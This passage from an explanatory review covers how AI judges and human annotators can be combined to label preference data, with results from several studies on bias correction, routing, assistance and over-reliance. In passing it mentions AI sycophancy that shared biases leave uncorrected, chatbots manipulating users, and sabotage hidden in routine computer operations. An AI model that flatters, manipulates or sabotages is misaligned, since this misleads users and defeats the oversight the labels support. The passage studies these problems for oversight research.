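When the label errors were random flips, the correction closed about 90% of the gap between uncorrected labels and fully correct ones. When the errors came from a real model, it closed about 60%. In a similar test on summaries, where the two models agreed on 78% of pairs, the second method closed only about a fifth of the gap. It raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%, compared with 84.3% for correct labels. Real errors favour particular kinds of response, so the 60% and one-fifth figures are a better guide to what a developer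 should expect.

The DPO experiments also don't include a comparison with training on the human-labelled fifth alone. By the arithmetic above, a labeller that disagrees with people on 40% of pairs may add more noise than information. That arithmetic is for estimating a percentage, which is simpler than training a policy, so it may not carry over exactly. Still, the correction could have done well mainly because it gave the correct labels more influence.

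At best, the correction recovers the human label, including its errors. In the example, people may have preferred A less often because they missed confident false statements in B's responses. The judge's 70% would then have been closer to the truth, and the correction would have made the estimate worse. The method also cannot correct a bias that people and the judge share. If both reward flattery equally, the estimated bias is zero. When the developer can name the fault, constraining the reward model's weights is more useful, as Gaebler and colleagues did for sycophancy.

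### Sending each pair to the better judge

Another option is to let the AI label the pairs it is confident about and give the rest to people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. People and an AI that could search the web marked the sentences as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common answer.

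The AI labelled 87.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were more accurate than the AI (71.3% versus 60.5%). Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences.

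Two tests in 2026 that covered a wider range of tasks found much less benefit from combining human and AI labels. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions about facts, long documents, specialist knowledge and deception. GPT-5 mini alone scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. The best combination scored 69.3%, a gain over GPT-5 mini too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance.

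*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 items on which people and AI were more evenly matched. The majority vote of three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. People were right and Claude wrong on 12.7%, so always choosing the correct source would give 78.0% accuracy. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help. Even when they used the test results to pick the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

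The 78.0% figure overstates the opportunity because it includes lucky guesses. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each is right half the time, and someone who always knew which to trust would score 75%. No real selection rule could achieve that, because the coin tosses contain no information. Some of the 12.7% is probably similar luck.

Still, people seem to add something that a second AI doesn't. The errors of Claude and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, while people's errors had a correlation of about 0.41 with either model's. Choosing perfectly between the two models would have scored 74.9% on the test items, compared with at least 78.1% for choosing perfectly between people and one model.

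### Which pairs to give to people

The type of question may be a better guide than the AI's confidence when deciding whether to use the human or the AI label. When Xu, Dahmani and colleagues read through the disagreements, they found that people did well on facts they could look up in a single search, while the AI was better when the answer required several steps. In conversations where a chatbot might be manipulating the user, people noticed social tricks and the AI noticed technical threats. People recognised sabotage that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine computer operations. Shi, Christ and colleagues similarly found that people corrected the AI much more often on deception than on bias and fairness.

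These patterns are only a starting point. Shi, Christ and colleagues had a language model choose between people and AI based on the content of the question. The model found more of the useful human corrections than one confidence-based method did, but it also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

All three studies used questions with known answers. For preference labels, Xu and colleagues report much better results in *RLTHF*. They had a general language model label every pair, trained a reward model on those labels, and used its scores to find the pairs the language model had probably mislabelled. People then labelled only those pairs. After several rounds, the combined labels matched the quality of a fully human-labelled dataset with 6–7% of the human work.

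This was an easier problem because the goal was to reproduce the human labels. The human label counted as correct whenever the two sources disagreed, so the method only had to find likely disagreements. In the other studies, people could be wrong too, so sending them a pair could replace a correct AI label with a wrong human one. A developer who wants accurate answers has to allow for such errors, while one who wants to match a particular group's taste can treat that group's labels as correct. Pairs that divide people are harder still, because their text helps only slightly in identifying them and one more human label does not settle them.

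### Showing people the AI's work

People can also label with an AI's help, but the results depend on what they are shown. In one round of their study, Jain and colleagues gave separate groups different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. Search results with quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong.

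When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the AI was right (86%) but significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. The two effects cancelled out. Showing the verdict with a confidence score caused the same over-reliance, even though the scores were fairly accurate and the interface warned people that the AI could be mistaken.

Overall accuracy was 91.3% when people who were shown evidence judged the low-confidence sentences, and 89.3% when unassisted people judged them. But the assisted labels came from a later round, and some of those people had already practised the task. Practice clearly helped, as unaided people's accuracy across all sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a further round. In that round, evidence no longer helped annotators, and the fullest version of the AI's work lowered their accuracy. Assistance that helps new annotators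 may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

Shi, Christ and colleagues found the same problem when they offered people up to three AI-written answers with short explanations. They shuffled the answers and hid the AI's confidence to discourage people from deferring to it. People's accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions that Claude got right but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer looking only at the average would have missed that people caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes. The researchers caution that their comparison doesn't prove the help caused the drop, but the drop fits the earlier results.

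### How well people check suggestions

The cheapest form of human review is to show people an AI's label and ask whether it is right. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people, who checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as an AI's suggestion, but they had written all the figures themselves and knew which were wrong.

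Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type corrections rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy did not fall. The extra work made people more reluctant to disagree, which matters most when missing an error is worse than rejecting a correct suggestion.

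About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those more favourable to AI missed more errors and were less accurate, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This is a correlation, since the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

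People caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Preference labels often depend on similar judgement, so people who review AI labels may mostly catch the obvious mistakes.

When people choose between two responses, agreeing with the AI and overruling it each take one click, so overruling it need not involve extra typing. It could involve more typing if the interface asks for a written reason only when a person overrules the AI. Asking for a reason in both cases would make the effort equal. Another option is to record the person's choice before showing the AI's, which Shi, Christ and colleagues suggest but did not test.

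### When human labels are partly AI labels

All these designs work best when people bring information that the AI lacks, but paid annotators may be using language models without saying so. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke records and an AI-text detector to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The share could be lower among preference labellers, because choosing between two responses takes much less effort than summarising, but language models have since become better and easier to use, which could raise it.

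Undisclosed AI use would weaken the statistical correction in particular. Suppose 30% of the human labels in the earlier example were copied from the AI judge. The apparent human preference for A would rise from 61% to about 63%, the estimated bias would shrink from 7 points to 5, and the corrected estimate would be 65% instead of 63%. Agreement between people and the judge would also rise, so the usual check would make the labels look more trustworthy.
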